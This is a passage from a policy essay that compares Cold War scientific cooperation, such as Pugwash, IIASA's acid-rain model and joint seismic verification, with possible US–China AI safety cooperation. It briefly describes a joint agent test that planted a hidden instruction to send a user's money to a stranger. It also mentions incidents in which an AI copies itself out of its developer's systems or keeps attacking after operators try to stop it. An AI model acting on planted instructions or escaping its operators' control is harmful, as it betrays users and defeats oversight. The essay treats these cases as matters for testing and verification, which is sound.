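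Xi visited Washington a few days later. The two governments announced a regular dialogue, with the next meeting due by November, and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House said that both governments had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua still called it artificial intelligence in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

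In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before their release, as reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, and Bessent afterwards announced an agreement on military use. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. Only the first version would clearly cover a drone choosing a target. Either version goes further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but neither country has explained how the other could check its compliance.

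In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said American companies had to stay ahead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi are next due to meet in Miami in mid-December.

After seven months, then, there is a dialogue, a channel with undefined rules and a promise about military decisions. Xiao had recommended the channel in May, and her centre at Tsinghua runs the Chinese side of the Brookings dialogue, so private talks may have helped prepare the channel. But Cai had also recommended one, and hotlines were already familiar from the Cold War. As with Gromyko's 1962 proposal, too many people were suggesting the same thing for anyone to identify a single source.

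### Who has the knowledge and who has the access

Pugwash needed people who understood the weapons and people whom governments would listen to, but few of its Western leaders were both. Rotblat and Rabinowitch had moved into biological research by the time they were running it, and they relied on colleagues such as Wiesner for access to governments. It helped that much of the relevant science was public. A university seismologist who didn't know how to build a bomb could still judge whether a black box would work.

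AI scientists such as Bengio and Hinton can similarly explain why a system might deceive its makers, or which abilities would be most dangerous. They know less about how a particular company's newest model behaves, because its developers hold that information. The International Dialogues therefore have the expertise to propose red lines, but only some of the information they would need to judge whether a model has crossed one. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has experience of diplomacy and defence, but less technical knowledge.

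Access to governments is uneven, as it was in the 1960s. Chinese participants often work at state universities or institutes that advise the government, which presumably hears what they learn. Western critics may again call them tools of their state, but their government connections will again make them the ones worth meeting. In Washington, the AI companies have the most direct access. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Bessent said in May that the three big American developers had been "very good partners" and that everything they did was voluntary. Independent American scientists have to compete with these companies for the same officials' attention.

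Scientists today would also find it harder to know which officials to approach. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither government has a structure that combines the technical ability to evaluate models with authority over national security. On the American side, it lists nine bodies with some role in the subject, from the Treasury to the National Security Agency, and finds that none is clearly responsible for either testing models or talks with China. A scientist who came home with a good idea in 1962 could take it to the president's science adviser, but today might have to persuade several agencies that disagree about who is in charge.

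The obvious remedy is to invite people from the companies, and some of this is happening. Staff from American and Chinese developers helped to write the Singapore research priorities. CISS, Xiao's centre at Tsinghua, produced a podcast on the new dialogue that covers what industry's first-hand experience could add to track two. One of the podcast's guests heads a research group on technology ethics at Alibaba, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance.

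Company staff would find it hard to speak in a purely personal capacity about a product their employer sells, and an American engineer who describes an unreleased model to a Chinese competitor may break a contract or an export rule. They also have a financial interest in which risks governments decide to regulate, whereas few of Pugwash's physicists had a financial stake in nuclear weapons.

One way to limit these problems, modeled on Pugwash's working groups, is to give a few people a narrow question that they can answer without revealing how a model works. A good question would be which events are serious enough to justify a call on the undefined incident channel. Three American and three Chinese safety specialists, some of them from companies, could draw up a list, with events such as a model copying itself out of its developer's computers or an AI system continuing a cyberattack after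 its operators try to stop it. They could do this from their experience of what goes wrong, without secret data. If their list appeared in the official rules a few months later, that would be better evidence of influence than Pugwash could usually offer.

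## What joint research and joint measurement produced

Joint research leaves models, data and instruments that outsiders can examine years later, while private talks leave little evidence of who persuaded whom. IIASA's clearest success is a computer model of acid rain that European governments used to negotiate a treaty in 1994. Its largest Cold War project was a study of the world's energy supply, and a researcher at the institute who checked the calculations found serious problems. Outside IIASA, American and Soviet scientists began measuring nuclear explosions together in the 1980s, and a later arms control agreement named two of the stations that grew out of their work.

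### How the acid rain model worked

Coal and oil power stations emit sulphur dioxide, which the wind often carries across several borders before it falls as acid rain. By the 1980s, fish had disappeared from thousands of northern lakes, and conifers in Germany's Black Forest were losing their needles. Some of Europe's worst pollution came from East Germany and Soviet Ukraine, so Western countries could not solve the problem alone.

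In 1983 IIASA began to build RAINS, the Regional Acidification Information and Simulation model. The University of Oslo economist Førsund (1999), in *Modelling Transboundary Air Pollution*, sets out its structure. For sulphur, the calculation has five main steps:

1. The model takes a forecast of each country's energy use and works out how much sulphur the country will emit under its current rules.
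2. It divides the map of Europe into squares 150 kilometres wide. For each country and square, a "transfer coefficient" gives the share of the country's emissions that lands there, based on wind, rain and readings from monitoring stations. Adding up every country's contribution, plus a background amount from elsewhere, gives the total deposition in the square.
3. It compares this total with the square's critical load, the most acid that its ecosystems can take each year without long-term damage. Soil formed from limestone neutralises a lot of acid, and soil formed from granite very little.
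4. It lists what each country could do to cut emissions, such as burning low-sulphur coal or cleaning the gas in power station chimneys, and ranks these measures by cost per tonne.
5. It searches for the cheapest combination of national cuts that brings every square down to its target.

Meeting the critical load everywhere would have cost too much, so the negotiators used a compromise called gap closure. Deposition in each square had to fall by the same percentage of the gap between the square's 1980 deposition and its critical load. The calculations for the 1994 treaty set that percentage at 60.

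An invented example shows why this produces unequal cuts. Countries A and B each emit 100,000 tonnes of sulphur a year. A fifth of A's sulphur and a twentieth of B's land in the same lake district, which receives 25,000 tonnes in total. The district's critical load is 10,000 tonnes, so the gap is 15,000, and closing 60 per cent of it means keeping out 9,000 tonnes. Cutting a tonne of emissions costs €500 in A and €1,000 in B.

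If both countries cut by the same percentage, each has to cut 36 per cent. But keeping one tonne out of the lake district costs €2,500 in A (five tonnes at €500 each) and €20,000 in B (twenty tonnes at €1,000 each), so it is cheapest to make all the cuts in A.

| Plan (illustration) | A cuts | B cuts | A pays | B pays | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal percentages | 36,000 tonnes | 36,000 tonnes | €18 million | €36 million | €54 million |
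| Cheapest cuts | 45,000 tonnes | None | €22.5 million | Nothing | €22.5 million |
| Cheapest cuts, with B giving A €10 million | 45,000 tonnes | None | €12.5 million | €10 million | €22.5 million |

The cheapest plan saves €31.5 million, but A would reject it because it would pay more than under equal cuts. If B pays A €10 million, both countries do better than under equal cuts. A model like RAINS can find the cheapest cuts, but the governments have to bargain over how to divide the saving.

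### From the model to the 1994 treaty

A 1985 agreement had set a cut of 30 per cent for every country that joined it. For the next treaty, negotiators at first wanted a uniform cut of 60 per cent. *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems* (Hordijk and Amann, 2007) describes how sample calculations with RAINS slowly changed their minds. Targeted cuts protect more forests and lakes for the same money, because less of it goes to reducing pollution that does little harm. Equal cuts look fair, however, and targeted cuts can put the industries that pay for them at a disadvantage.

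In 1992 the negotiators asked IIASA to analyse several scenarios. In one of them, the share of Europe's ecosystems receiving more sulphur than they could tolerate fell from 30 per cent in 1990 to 7 per cent. With small changes, this scenario became the basis of the Second Sulphur Protocol, which 33 governments agreed in Oslo in 1994. Hordijk and Amann estimated the saving compared with equal cuts at several billion euros a year.

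Both men had led the work on RAINS, so they had reason to praise it. But Førsund, writing from outside the institute, called it the best example so far of an environmental economics model in real use. He also credited its cost calculations and the idea of critical loads with producing the first international agreement in which cuts in a pollutant differed significantly between countries.

Governments trusted the model partly because its builders came from many countries. A model built only by Swedes or only by Russians would have aroused suspicion. IIASA's staff also went through the input data with each country separately, and officials could learn to run the model themselves in a few hours. Many governments had known little about the cost of cleaning up their own industry. Førsund thinks they probably fully understand those costs now only because they took part in the negotiations.

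The success has some limits as a Cold War precedent. IIASA built RAINS while Europe was divided, and UN negotiators had used it since 1986, but the treaty came almost five years after the Berlin Wall fell. Europe's sulphur emissions fell by more than 60 per cent in about twenty years, but partly because countries changed fuels and much of Eastern Europe's heavy industry closed. Even with the model, some governments were less keen than others. Spain, for example, came late to a policy that northern countries had shaped around their own concerns and knowledge.

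### The energy study and its critics

*Energy in a Finite World*, published in 1981 after seven years' work, divided the world into seven regions and described how each might produce and use energy until 2030. The energy delivered to users grew about fourfold between 1975 and 2030 in its "high" scenario and about two and a half times in its "low" scenario. Both scenarios relied heavily on coal and nuclear power. The study concluded that only a narrow range of energy policies would be workable.

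Bill Keepin, a researcher at IIASA, then examined the study's computer models. *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios* (Keepin, 1983) concluded that the data did not justify some of the study's major conclusions. A journal article, *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (Keepin, 1984), compared the models' inputs with their outputs. It found that several of the main results were "effectively prescribed" in the input data, which passed through the models unchanged. For instance, the analysts had capped coal mining in a region made up of Western Europe, Japan, Australia and a few other countries, and the model's coal output followed that cap for fifty years. Keepin could reproduce such results with simple arithmetic.

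He also found that small changes in the assumptions could greatly change the results, which the study had described as robust. The British sociologist Brian Wynne wrote a companion article about how institutions shape models and policymakers' use of them.

Wolf Häfele, who had led the study, and his colleague Rogner replied in a paper that reused Keepin's title, *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios* (Häfele and Rogner 1984). They argued that Keepin had misunderstood the models, which served to keep a huge set of assumptions consistent, so that one region did not import coal that no other region could mine. The scenarios were not forecasts. The results were easy to calculate, they argued, only because others had already spent years researching the resources and technology behind the inputs. They also saw the dispute as part of an old quarrel between supporters of large power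 plants and supporters of conservation and small-scale renewable energy, and they did not want to tell poor countries to manage with little energy.

They also found a mistake in Keepin's claim that nuclear power would disappear from North America's low scenario if it cost 16 per cent more and the limit on coal rose by 7 per cent. The 7 per cent was a total over the whole period, and his figures for 2030 raised the limit by almost 40 per cent. When Häfele and Rogner reran the model with changes of 16 and 7 per cent, nuclear power remained in the scenario.

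This correction helps their case less than it seems to, because in their own rerun North America's nuclear output in 2030 still fell by two-thirds, from an average of 491 gigawatts to 160. Keepin was wrong about the size of the effect but right that modest changes in cost could transform the result. The study's scenarios were not forecasts, but it drew urgent policy recommendations from them, and few ministers would have seen the difference. The United States and Canada now generate about a fifth of the nuclear power that the low scenario gave them for 2030.

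RAINS also depended on its inputs, but scientists could compare its transfer coefficients with measurements of actual rain, and each government could correct its own cost figures. By contrast, nobody in 1981 could measure the price of nuclear power in 2030. IIASA deserves credit for publishing both the criticism and the defence as working papers.

### What outside reviewers found

The US National Science Foundation commissioned outside reviews of IIASA in 1976 and 1979. Experts visited the institute in Laxenburg and assessed its publications, and the reviewers surveyed Americans who had worked there. From 1993, three outside committees took turns visiting, each reviewing a third of the research. McDonald reports that every review praised some projects and found others that should be strengthened or closed. The projects he singles out include a study of insect outbreaks in North American forests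 and early estimates of how global warming would affect farming.

Some judgements were critical. When the Reagan administration cut off funding, it cited poor research as one reason, though Congress disagreed. The Royal Society complained of a "lack of intellectual merit" in the research plan but later withdrew the complaint. McDonald's verdict is favourable, but he co-wrote the summary volume of the energy study.

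His finding that personal understanding rarely affected policy is more convincing because it goes against his institute's interest. Many staff made friends across the East–West divide, and a few married. Some Westerners saw the Soviet system up close and decided it was even worse than they had thought. Solly Zuckerman, one of the founders, wrote in 1988 that IIASA had "little to boast about" in improving East–West understanding.

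Personal contacts occasionally influenced policy. In 1989 one of Gorbachev's economic advisers asked IIASA to bring Eastern and Western economists together to plan Soviet reforms. Gorbachev made little use of the results, but Boris Yeltsin later used them more and appointed Petr Aven, a member of the project, as a minister. Negotiators could use RAINS without having met a scientist from the other side, so it did not depend on such luck.

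### Seismometers beside the test sites

In July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests and announced that verification would not be an obstacle to a permanent ban. The Reagan administration opposed a ban and said it could not measure Soviet explosions accurately enough to enforce even the existing limits. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed that scientists try out the verification. Six days later, on 28 May, it signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences under which each side would help to set up three seismic stations about 200 kilometres from the other's main test site.

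*The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1987) gives the account of the NRDC physicist who negotiated the agreement. The NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks and obtained an American export licence in little more than a week. The first station in Kazakhstan opened on 9 July 1986. The Soviet leadership formally endorsed the project the same day in a decision headed *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986). A participating American scientist told the Los Angeles Times, in *UC San Diego Seismologists*, that he suspected the Soviets had more than scientific motives but still expected valuable experiments.

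The stations recorded earthquakes, industrial explosions, American nuclear tests in Nevada and background ground noise. The noise determines how small an explosion a station can detect, and therefore which secret tests it can catch. In September 1987 the two teams set off three large chemical explosions to see how well the stations picked them up.

The recordings of Nevada tests were useful in a dispute over whether the Soviet Union was complying with a treaty, signed in 1974, that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The US had accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. But the rock beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock beneath Kazakhstan does, so a bomb of the same size looks bigger when tested in Kazakhstan. American officials had not corrected enough for this difference. They knew the size of their own tests, so recording those tests in Kazakhstan showed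 how much the waves weakened on the way. The same correction applies to waves travelling from Kazakhstan to Nevada. Cochran's early results were consistent with Soviet compliance, and in 1988 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reached the same conclusion from a wider range of studies.

Both governments hindered the project. After the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it insisted on switching the stations off around each of its own tests. A military officer flew in to seal the instruments, and delays in restarting them kept the stations off about half the time. This did not ruin the project, whose main purpose was to show that scientists could detect unannounced tests.

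The Reagan administration limited Soviet seismologists to seven-day visits unless they first went to the Nevada test site to watch an explosion and a demonstration of Washington's preferred measuring method. The Soviets refused, so the two teams had to choose the Nevada station sites while at a laboratory in California, using slides, maps and rock samples. American scientists then set up temporary instruments without their Soviet colleagues.

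Private scientists could still go first because their agreement did not commit Washington to anything. An official project would have suggested that the administration was preparing for a test ban it did not want. NRDC needed no money from Congress, and it put the American stations on land outside the government's test site. The Soviet side of the project was hardly private, since the Academy could not have let foreigners near a nuclear test site without the state's approval. Velikhov, the Academy's vice-president, obtained that approval in days because Gorbachev wanted to show that a ban could work.

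### The official experiment of 1988

The governments followed with the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each allowed the other's specialists to measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The first took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

The Americans wanted to demonstrate CORRTEX, a way of measuring an explosion from a few metres or tens of metres away. Technicians lower a cable into a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and electrical pulses show how quickly it shortens. A bigger bomb produces a faster shock wave at a given distance. The Soviets preferred seismic measurements, which are much cheaper and do not require foreigners to drill beside the bomb. Using both methods on the same explosion let each side check one against the other. *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*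 (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) calculated the Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons from seismic waves.

CORRTEX can measure an explosion only if the other side says where the bomb is, so it could check a limit on declared tests but could not find secret ones. The private stations were designed mainly to find secret tests. In 1988 Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, wrote that time spent experimenting with ways to monitor permitted tests made it easier to stave off a complete ban. Cochran (1990), who was campaigning for a ban, quoted this in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* as evidence that Washington had used the experiment to delay, and Gaffney's remark does support that claim.

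The measurements improved. When the superpowers signed the 1974 treaty, an explosion that American stations outside the Soviet Union measured at 150 kilotons might have been anywhere from 75 to 300. By 1990, according to Cochran, either method was accurate to about 30 per cent. Stations inside the Soviet Union that could record a type of wave trapped in the earth's crust reduced the error to about 15 per cent.

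The new rules for checking the 1974 treaty allowed both methods, and the treaty took effect in December 1990. The rules named three Soviet seismic stations for American use. Two, at Arti and Obninsk, came from a second agreement between NRDC and the Academy in 1987, and the American government had since taken over funding the private network. The inclusion of these two stations is stronger evidence of influence than the 1962 proposal for sealed stations, which never appeared in a treaty. But the American government kept the results of the 1988 experiment classified, although the Soviets did not object to their release, so independent scientists could not fully check how well each method had worked.

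### Models, instruments and opinions

A shared model lets rivals agree on how to calculate something. Governments using RAINS could still disagree about the cost of cutting a chimney's emissions, but they could see how much a different cost would change the result. Rivals who share an instrument can agree on a reading, as Moscow and Washington could with a seismometer even though they disagreed about nuclear deterrence. Statements of shared opinion, such as the declarations of Pugwash or the International Dialogues on AI Safety, record what the signatories believe, and a government that disagrees can ignore them.

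Joint opinions are quicker to produce than models or instruments and can lead to them, as when Pugwash scientists proposed the sealed seismic stations. Models and instruments remain useful after the people who built them go home, but they can also mislead in ways that are harder to notice. In the energy study, running assumptions through a computer made them look like findings, and uncorrected seismic readings made a country appear to be violating a treaty it was probably obeying.

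### Joint tests by government institutes

The network of government AI safety institutes, formed in 2024 and now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has begun to build shared tools for measuring AI. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led its first joint test in November 2024. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) calls this test a proof of concept. A second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

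A third joint exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led one part, which covered fraud and leaks of private information in English and eight other languages. Britain led the other, which covered cyberattacks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

In Singapore's part, the testers gave two models the same tasks and a set of imitation tools, so that no real money or data was at risk. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, or a batch of messages to post, one of which included a password. An agent failed if it did the harmful thing, and it could also fail by refusing the harmless task.

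Two other models then judged each result. People who knew the language checked those verdicts, and the testers counted how often the humans and the models disagreed. This check is comparable to correcting for the rock beneath Nevada, because a judge that misreads Swahili could make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Seah and colleagues say the main purpose was to improve the methods, not to rank the models.

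China was not a founding member of the network and is not listed among the participants in the second or third exercise, even though the third tested agents in Mandarin. The United States is also missing from both lists, although it had helped to lead the pilot. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names Singapore, Japan and Britain as the leaders of the second exercise, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also taking part. The exercises show that countries on good terms can test models together, but the United States and China, which build most of the leading models, have not yet tried it with each other.

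### What an institute could build

A neutral institute could start by comparing methods of testing AI, as the 1988 experiment compared methods of measuring explosions. Suppose an American team gives a model one attempt at each of 100 hacking tasks and it solves 20, while a Chinese team gives the same model ten attempts at each and it solves 55. Each government might conclude that the other's testers were hiding something, even though the scores differed only because of the number of attempts. At the institute, both teams could test the same open-weight model by both methods and publish a way to convert between the scores. They could begin with harmless puzzles instead of hacking tasks. Each country could then test its closed models at home and report scores that the other could interpret.

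Private groups could go first, as NRDC did. If the two teams used an open-weight model, they would not need access to a company's secrets or a new agreement between governments. The Chinese team would probably need official approval, but so did the Soviet Academy. The results might be useful for the exchanges on testing that Bessent expects from the official dialogue.

A test of this kind has the same weakness as CORRTEX, because it measures only what the other side chooses to present. A country could submit one model and withhold a more dangerous one. Checking an agreement on AI would also require something more like the stations in Kazakhstan, which monitored for unannounced explosions. One possibility is a meter on a data centre's power supply that could show whether the computers are training a large new model or just answering users' questions. People should try hard to fool such a meter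 before anyone relies on it. The institute could do this on its own computers, with one team disguising a training run and another trying to find it.

A shared model of AI risk as a whole would be more likely to repeat the mistakes of the energy study. RAINS used critical loads, which scientists could estimate from the soil. There is no comparable figure for how capable an AI system can become before people lose control of it, so the model's results would depend mostly on the modellers' assumptions. Keepin's method would be a good check on any such model. If simple arithmetic on the inputs gives the same result, or a small change in one assumption reverses it, governments should not base a treaty on the model.

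A narrower model could work better. It could estimate how much warning a developer should give before releasing an AI system that can find flaws in widely used software. Hospitals and banks need time to repair those flaws before criminals get the same ability. How much time they need depends on measurable quantities, such as how many flaws the system finds and how long each kind of organisation takes to install a repair. Each country could supply its own repair times, as governments supplied their own costs to RAINS.

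## Surviving political ruptures

Joint models and tests take years to build, so an institute has to outlast the governments that founded it. IIASA nearly failed in 1982, when the United States government stopped supporting it and the Soviet government decided to leave as well. The institute survived and has since kept two members that are at war with each other.

### Washington withdraws

In 1981 the new Reagan administration proposed halving the budget of the international division of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that paid the American dues to IIASA. The division chose to drop IIASA. According to McDonald, it said that it had other priorities, especially programmes with a single partner country, that the Soviets did not give enough in return, and that the research was poor. Faced with such a large cut, the division had to drop something, so this first decision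 may have owed as much to the budget as to foreign policy.

Philip Handler, president of the National Academy of Sciences, protested to Congress and the secretary of state. Several Western European governments asked the administration to reconsider, and several hundred American scientists wrote letters. Congress restored the money for 1982. The administration removed it again from the next budget. Soon after the Belozerov affair, it added national security to its reasons. Congress rejected the first three reasons but left the judgement on security to the president.

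The Academy asked to stay, but George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, refused on 20 March 1982. He repeated the complaints about reciprocity and Soviet abuse of the institute, and added that staying would be inappropriate after the Polish government imposed martial law with Soviet backing. The institute could not have answered that last objection with better research or tighter security at Laxenburg. Keyworth suggested that the Academy give notice soon, and it agreed to leave at the end of the year. As a private body it could have refused, but the government funded its IIASA dues and much of its other work.

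### A new American member

IIASA's American supporters had formed a planning group in December 1981, before Keyworth's letter, under Charles Maechling, who had been Handler's legal adviser in the original negotiations. At first the group tried to change the administration's mind. After the letter it looked for another American organisation to take the seat and for private money to pay the dues. The administration and the National Academy both promised to stay neutral.

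Howard Raiffa, IIASA's first director, approached the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private learned society in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The Academy's council agreed that summer. The two academies and IIASA's Council passed matching resolutions, and the American Academy took over as the member on 1 January 1983, so American membership never lapsed.

For 1983 the American Academy raised $1.15 million, mostly from foundations and companies, which was 57 per cent of its dues. The Soviet member paid $1.92 million, its full dues for 1982, but the Council had raised dues by 6 per cent to cover Austrian inflation, so this was about 94 per cent of what it owed. It kept paying $1.92 million as the dues rose, and by 1986 it was about 18 per cent short.

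The American Academy also handled the debt openly. Each year it accepted a bill for the full dues and told the Council how much it expected to raise. The Council could then plan around the lower figure without formally giving the Americans a discount.

### Britain leaves and Moscow nearly follows

The Royal Society announced its withdrawal by telegram in May 1982, citing the American decision and the quality of the research plan. Another British academy, the Fellowship of Engineering, was willing to take its place, and IIASA's rules allowed this as they had in the United States, but the Fellowship could not find the money. McDonald notes that only the American member has raised enough private money to stay in after losing all its government funding, and attributes this to foundations that had both the money and an interest in the subject. French support also declined, unevenly, until the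 Council ended France's membership in 1993.

The greatest danger came from Moscow, where senior officials decided to withdraw from the institute. Premier Kosygin, who had backed it, had died in 1980, and other officials could now ask why the Soviet Union should pay for an American idea that the American government had abandoned. Jermen Gvishiani, the original Soviet negotiator, gathered several Communist Party secretaries to lobby his new superior, Guri Marchuk, against withdrawal. Marchuk hesitated but agreed, and then persuaded Yuri Andropov, who became Soviet leader in November 1982.

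This reversal depended on an official who had worked on the project for fifteen years and still knew whom to ask. Nothing in the charter could have produced it. An AI institute would need such officials in both capitals but could not count on them staying in office.

### The slow return of American support

In early 1984 the American Academy asked the government to resume funding. Secretary of State George Shultz agreed to allow money for individual projects, each subject to review. In October 1985 the Academy applied for $500,000 for six projects, but the National Security Council rejected the application in March 1987. Later applications succeeded, and NSF's support rose from $455,000 in fiscal year 1987 to $845,000 in 1989. But each review took fourteen or fifteen months, because officials had to clear the project on security grounds as well as judge the science.

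Other members envied an arrangement that let the Americans pay less and choose their favourite projects. By 1987 the United States was paying about half of what it owed, and most Eastern European members had cut their convertible-currency payments in proportion. The Council then revised the dues to match what members were paying.

The American Academy lost patience too, and in 1989 it decided to leave IIASA unless the government restored full dues by the end of the year. The State Department answered in August that its policy had not changed. But by November, officials from several agencies had found no remaining security reason to stay out. Communist governments were falling across Eastern Europe, and opposition in Washington had already weakened. Early that year, one official recalled that "fifty folks from DOD", the Defense Department, used to come to argue against IIASA whenever it was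 on an agenda.

The White House also saw a new use for the institute in climate research. At a conference in the Netherlands that November, the United States had refused to accept targets for cutting greenhouse gases, saying that too little was known about the economic effects. President George H. W. Bush told Allan Bromley, his science adviser, to create something that could supply the missing knowledge. Officials planned three regional research centres and considered adapting IIASA to serve Europe and Africa. On 28 December Bromley telephoned the American Academy to say that Bush wanted to take part in IIASA.

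The US government still would not pay plain "dues", but it would fund research on global environmental change and on the shift from central planning to markets. IIASA's next strategic plan, adopted in 1991, concentrated on both. The returning American member strongly influenced the programme, although other members also favoured research on global change.

### What saved the institute and what survival cost

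Nongovernmental membership gave the Americans a legal way to stay, but they needed private funding to use it. The other members mattered because an institute with only two members could hardly have continued as a joint venture after one left. For seven years, they also had to tolerate a founder that paid late, paid too little and attached conditions.

The Soviet decision to keep paying spared IIASA a second loss of income as large as the first. Suppose an institute gets a third of its income from each of two large members. If one withdraws and private donors replace 57 per cent of its dues, the institute loses about 14 per cent of its income, which it might manage by leaving posts unfilled. If the other then cuts its payment by 43 per cent, the total loss is about 29 per cent, and whole projects have to close.

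The institute survived, but with less money, without Britain, and with less control over its American funds. Its members also learned that they could pay half their dues and keep their seats. The Council had good reason to tolerate this in 1983, but by 1987 it had revised the dues for everyone.

### Russia's war on Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the national academies of both countries belonged to IIASA. ALLEA, the federation of European academies, suspended the Russian Academy of Sciences, but IIASA kept it as a member. According to IIASA, its director general, Albert van Jaarsveld, signed one letter that condemned the invasion and called for negotiations, and another, in *Nature*, that urged Western institutions not to cut all ties with Russian science. The second letter accepted that cooperation should stop wherever it had military implications, but warned that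 an institution that loses its standing as a neutral broker never regains it.

By contrast, CERN's Council, which consists of government representatives, suspended Russia's observer status two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine. In December 2023 it decided not to renew CERN's agreement with Russia. CERN (2023) announced that relations with Russian institutions would end on 30 November 2024, although scientists of Russian nationality could stay if they worked for an institution outside Russia.

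About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia had worked at CERN before the war, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). About 90 found posts in Europe or the United States that allowed them to remain. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to data for a year to finish their theses. CERN and its partners also had to cover 2.3 million Swiss francs a year in running costs and replace promised equipment worth 50 million francs.

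CERN made one exception. It kept a separate agreement with the sixteen-country Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow, but allowed no new joint projects. Opponents said the institute was international mostly in name, because nearly 80 per cent of its budget came from Russia.

Legal form explains some of the difference between CERN and IIASA. A minister's representative who votes to keep working with Russia commits a government, whereas an academy can cast the same vote more quietly. But Russia was only an observer at CERN, and most of CERN's members are European states that support Ukraine. At IIASA, Russia's academy had inherited a founder's seat, and the members include China, India and Iran. CERN might have made the same decision even if academies had run it.

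IIASA's policy held in the sense that both academies were still members at the end of 2025, when Russians were also among the largest national groups on the staff. IIASA's *Annual report 2022* says that the war had direct financial consequences, which the institute absorbed partly by admitting new members. Membership income stayed at about €11 million that year.

The war in Ukraine was still a milder test than an AI institute might face. IIASA was built around the United States and the Soviet Union, whereas this war is between Russia and Ukraine, and systems analysis is not at stake in it. Gerson Sher, who spent half a century promoting American scientific cooperation with the Soviet Union and its successors, told Physics Today that such cooperation would resume after the war but that this was "a hot war", unlike the Cold War. If American and Chinese forces fought over Taiwan, an AI institute's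 two main members would be at war with each other. Neither IIASA nor Pugwash has faced anything comparable. If the institute suspended its joint work at that point, keeping its building and archive would probably be a good outcome.

### IIASA's members and money today

IIASA had 19 members at the end of 2025, down from 23 in 2022. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel among them. Iran and Israel fought a war in June 2025, the same year the institute created places for up to three Iranian and two Israeli postdoctoral fellows annually. Britain has rejoined through its national research funding agency, but France has not.

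The American dues look secure on paper until 2030. In August 2025 NSF awarded IIASA $4,190,400 to cover them for five years, according to the federal award record in HigherGov's *Support for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA)*. That is about $838,000 a year, less than the American Academy raised privately for 1983 even before adjusting for inflation. According to the award's description, IIASA will support "American global leadership in science"; there is little in it about bridging political divides.

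The smaller payment makes IIASA less vulnerable to an American exit. The two superpowers once paid two-thirds of the budget between them, whereas the American award now equals roughly 8 per cent of all members' payments. Those payments make up only 27 per cent of the institute's income, while contracts and grants provide 71 per cent. However, some of the grants come from American agencies, which could also stop them.

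The National Academy of Sciences, which had returned as the American member after the American Academy gave up the role in 2003, has also now handed it over to NSF, as IIASA's *United States of America* confirms. The IIASA country dashboard still lists Debra Knopman, a RAND researcher who chairs the National Academies' committee for IIASA, in the Council seat. But American membership is less protected from the White House than it was in 1982, when the Reagan administration had to ask a private academy to leave. A president can now simply instruct a federal agency to do so. Another American organisation could still apply for the seat, though it would have to find the money quickly.

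China will double its contribution to IIASA starting in 2026. The institute needs the money, because membership income fell from €11.4 million in 2024 to €8.9 million in 2025, and staff accepted temporary cuts to help balance the budget. But if China's payments grow while America's do not, critics in Washington may start to describe IIASA as a Chinese-backed institute. IIASA ranks disruption from outside political and financial decisions as its greatest risk.

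The largest recent American withdrawal from international organisations did not include IIASA. President Trump's memorandum of 7 January 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), ordered the government to leave 66 organisations. The review behind the memorandum covered intergovernmental bodies, so the founders' choice of academies over governments may have helped IIASA again. The memorandum does list the Inter-American Institute for Global Change Research, an intergovernmental body that grew out of Bush's plan for three regional centres. That plan had also revived White House interest in IIASA.

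That comparison is suggestive, but legal form does not provide complete protection. The list also includes the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which has both governments and private groups as members. According to the memorandum, the president's review of further findings is ongoing.

### The remaking of the US AI Safety Institute

A government can quickly change the purpose of an AI safety body, as the United States has shown. The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the Commerce Department. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test major models before and after release.

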